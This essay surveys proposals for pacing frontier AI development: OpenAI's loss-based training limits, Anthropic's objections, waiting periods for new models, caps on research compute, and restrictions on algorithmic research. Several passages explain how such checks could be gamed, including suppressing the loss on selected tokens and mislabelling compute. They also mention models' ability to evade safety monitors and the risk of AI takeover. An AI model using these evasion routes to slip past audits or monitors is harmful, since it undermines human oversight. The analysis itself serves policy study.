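*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of OpenAI's proposal. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would agree on limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and wouldn't cross one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

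A limit on loss would appeal to anyone worried about falling compute requirements, because better pretraining methods show up in the loss. If a lab needed only a tenth of the compute to reach a loss of 0.70, a limit set at that loss would still apply. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus of METR, who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure for a limit but thought it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to make up so much of the recent acceleration.

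The limits would need to be ready before the labs reached them. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured for OpenAI since February 2026, loss would fall from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, compared with 11 months at the earlier rate.

Losses per token aren't directly comparable between companies, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, with a total loss of 180. If one model splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72. A limit of 0.75 would stop only the second. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would affect Anthropic first. Dividing the loss by characters instead of tokens gives both models 0.18 and largely solves the problem. OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was easy and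 that the company hadn't proposed a specific limit.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on 4 December, calls loss an excellent research tool and welcomes shared measures for pacing, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

First, loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, which is largely why o3 scored 149 on capability and GPT-4o only 127 at nearly the same loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan sees loss as a lower bound on capability, not an upper one, so a higher loss doesn't show that a model is weak.

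The second drawback is that developers could game the metric. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan thinks a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter "Z" gives it a probability of zero. Since −ln 0 is infinite, a single "Z" in the test makes the model's perplexity infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable.

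That trick would be obvious, but a milder one might not be. Suppose a developer made its model much worse at predicting one token in every hundred, adding 10 to the loss on each. The average loss would rise by 0.10, equivalent to undoing about eight months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate. If those tokens were of little use to customers, the model would still be almost as useful to them.

Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data and briefly retrain the model to bring out any ability the developer had suppressed. They admit that some cases would be unclear. For example, a company might have honest reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to change how it splits text, and either could alter the loss.

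The third drawback Kaplan identifies is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic's interest in the outcome is less clear than in the dispute over its proposed 10^25 threshold. It would benefit from a limit that constrained its competitors more, but an unadjusted loss limit would probably constrain Anthropic first.

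Loss limits have another problem that matters more for compute thresholds. Lorica notes that labs could use the time under a limit to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, meaning progress that nobody is using yet. If a limit lasted a year and methods improved tenfold, a lab could use the same compute to match a run ten times larger as soon as the limit ended. If research went twice as fast, the gain over that year would be a hundredfold.

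The compute needed to reach the limit would fall by the same factor, so more developers could reach it, including some that never agreed to the limit. If somebody stole the unused methods, a rival could get far ahead. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a theft by China would probably end the slowdown.

Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal. An overhang does net harm only if the harm from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the delay, and they expect the companies to improve a rough standard once they have one. They would like the proposal much more if it also restrained research on pretraining methods. Their biggest doubt is that a loss limit may regulate the wrong stage of training during a takeoff, when regulation matters most. Today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman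 AI researchers, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

### Making new models wait

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitors and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors working in the labs to check these figures on unreleased models. The measurements would support a proposal from Anthropic's Dario Amodei that labs wait a set number of days before using a new model that advances the frontier for AI research. Lifland and colleagues had suggested a similar rule in August, with a wait of perhaps nine months.

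A waiting period slows the feedback loop directly. If each new model takes a month to train and must then wait nine months, four generations take at least 40 months, however good the models are at research. That should prevent a takeoff in which each generation arrives sooner than the last.

A waiting period would do less to slow the first fall in the compute requirement, because a lab could keep using models that had already finished the wait. If those models made research ten times faster, the requirement would still fall tenfold in about five weeks. The rule therefore has to take effect before any permitted model can speed up research that much.

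Enforcement is also awkward. An engineer may use the same model to fix a website and to improve a training run, so auditors would have to decide which requests count as AI research. The lab would also own a model much stronger than the ones it was allowed to use, and that model would be a good target for thieves.

### Caps on research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes slowing the research that makes thresholds obsolete. Each company would limit the share of its compute used for making AI more capable and move the rest to customers and safety work. This capabilities work would include experiments on algorithms and data, generating training data, training better models, and running AI agents that help with any of these.

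Their illustration shows how large the shift would be. The figures are rounded examples, and no company has published a breakdown of this kind.

| Use of compute | Without a limit | With reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Their main estimate uses a stricter cap of 15%. They roughly estimate that this cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year if it started in January 2027. They don't think the delay would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up something more durable.

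The earlier model of research, in which progress depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, gives a rough estimate of the effect. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities work uses about 66% of compute, including customer traffic that the company later trains on. Cutting that share to 15% reduces it by a factor of 4.4. If people do the research, the cut affects only the compute for experiments, so progress slows by √4.4, or about 2.1×. If AI does the research, the researchers also run on the capped chips, so progress slows by the full 4.4×. If AI would otherwise have made research ten times faster, a tenfold fall in the compute requirement would then take about 23 weeks instead of five.

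A cap on research compute therefore has more effect in a takeoff than in normal times, unlike nearly every other rule considered here. The true effect would be somewhat smaller, because a lab would drop its least promising experiments first. But the Commission could complete a delegated act in 23 weeks, though not in five.

Because the cap limits research to a share of a company's compute, it protects less as the company buys more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. If a company's compute grew that fast, 15% of its total would match 66% of today's total after about 13 months, which is close to the one-year delay that Larsen and Dean expect. A cap on the absolute amount of research compute would last longer, though companies would probably resist it more.

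The plan depends on knowing what the chips are being used for. Each company would log every job on its chips, including the user, the type of chip, the hours and the data or code involved. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs, and an outside auditor would check the totals. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the fuller online version of the plan, suggests a public disclosure every two weeks, including descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as non-capabilities work. The disclosures would start as part of the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, then move to financial filings or another channel with real liability for false statements.

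Dean and Larsen think the basic version would fail against a company determined to cheat. The company could, for example, rent compute elsewhere or label capabilities research as something else. They argue that with stronger auditing, the error could be about 6% even under heavy pressure to evade the rules.

An error that small would be easily small enough for slowing a company's research as a whole, but too large for spotting a single dangerous run after a breakthrough. If the error means 6% of total compute, a lab with 100,000 H100s could hide 6,000 of them. Those chips could perform 6 × 10^24 FLOP in a month, six times what capability X needed after the hundredfold gain in the earlier scenario.

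Lifland and colleagues describe a variant that avoids some of the sorting. A company would have to spend at least, say, 70% of its compute on outside customers and 25% on transparent safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors wouldn't need to judge whether the safety work was really about safety, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results, so any capabilities research included in that work would help its competitors. In a takeoff that could backfire, because a published method for cutting the compute requirement would be available to every small developer at once.

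Compute caps create an overhang too, since a company could move its chips back to research very quickly. But it would still have to do the research, whereas under a loss limit the better methods would already exist and could be used or stolen. A compute cap is therefore the better choice for anyone who mainly wants to stop the compute requirement from falling.

### How little compute a discovery takes

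A cap on the largest companies leaves everyone else free to look for better algorithms. To find out how much of this research a stricter cap would prevent, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it estimated the compute used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware they ran on. The last column below converts some of the compute estimates to running time on a single H100 at 40% of its peak speed.

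| Innovation | Purpose | Compute for the experiments | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 FLOP | 6 hours |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 28 hours |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps training stable | 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 4 days |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Reduces memory traffic | 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 18 days |
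| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads a model's training memory over many chips | Negligible | Needed the speed of about 50 H100s at once |

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. Half would have been possible under a limit of eight H100s per developer, and about half under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and need no full training run to check. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

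The cap is probably weaker than it looks when every innovation counts equally. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer produced a larger gain than all the other innovations combined, and it would have fit easily under the cap. Researchers under a cap would also use less compute by stopping weak experiments early and looking for ideas that take little compute to test.

Other omissions have the opposite effect, making the catalogue understate how much compute each innovation took. It leaves out failed experiments, the earlier work each paper built on and later tests at larger scale. Those later tests mattered a great deal for the Transformer, because its advantage over older networks grew with the size of the run. Somebody would probably still have invented it under an eight-chip cap, but learning how useful it was might have taken years. The catalogue also covers only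 pretraining innovations in two families of open-weight models, so it can't show how much compute the leading labs' secret methods took.

Experiments are getting bigger, which should make caps more effective. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the total compute used rose about 2.5× a year. If the trends continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, and those with substantial training runs would take a median of about 10^24 FLOP. Caps at that level might slow research noticeably. But experiments may have grown partly because researchers had more chips.

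AI systems that do research change the calculation again, because they need chips to run on. By the earlier estimate, an eight-H100 server could run about 24 agents with a trillion-parameter model, which would leave no compute for experiments. A small developer under such a cap could still find new methods, but it couldn't run its own takeoff at anything like a large lab's speed.

### Restricting the research itself

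Barnett would address the weakness of caps by combining them with other measures, such as legal frameworks. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes furthest, restricting research as well as chips. A law that restricts research could in principle stop the compute requirement from falling at all, which no threshold can do.

A ban on research into methods that reduce the compute AI needs would be very hard to enforce. Inspectors can look for chips, but developing a new training method may take only a few pages of mathematics and a day of computing on one rented chip. People with the relevant skills work in universities and companies all over the world, and much of their work on reducing compute is ordinary engineering. Officials could supervise the few companies with the largest research clusters and forbid publication of certain methods, but they couldn't reliably find a private group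 that ignored the ban.

Regulators might get more help from AI company employees than one would expect. Lifland and colleagues cite an open letter, signed by more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, that asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. People who signed it might report a colleague's secret project. But the letter did not ask for a ban on research, which would surely have less support.

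The objection based on freedom of research is at least as strong. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research shall be free of constraint. In the United States, a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, so a ban on publishing algorithms would face a serious challenge. A limit on how many chips a company may use for research would probably be easier to defend, since it wouldn't forbid anyone to study or publish an idea.

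Governments have restricted dangerous knowledge before. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside the government. From 2014 to 2017, the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Neither precedent fits AI closely. Weapons design is a narrow subject with few civilian uses, while a method that reduces the compute needed to train a dangerous model also reduces the compute needed to train a medical one. A pause in government funding would have little effect on AI because private companies fund most of the leading research.

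Barnett accepts that restrictions would delay the benefits of AI along with the risks, and thinks some delay is worth it. That judgement depends on how likely a fast takeoff is. If the odds are near even, as in Tadepalli's model, a temporary limit on the few labs able to start a fast takeoff is much easier to justify than a permanent limit on everyone who studies algorithms.

A ban on publication would also make thresholds harder to update, because regulators learn about falling compute requirements largely from published work. A milder rule would leave researchers free to publish and require large developers to tell the regulator, in confidence, how much compute their latest methods save. The regulator would need only the size of the saving at a few scales, not the method, so a leak would do less damage. It could then apply an effective-compute threshold without waiting a year or two for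 outsiders to reconstruct the trend. In a fast takeoff, the reports would have to arrive every week or two, and the regulator would need the power to act on them without a new law.
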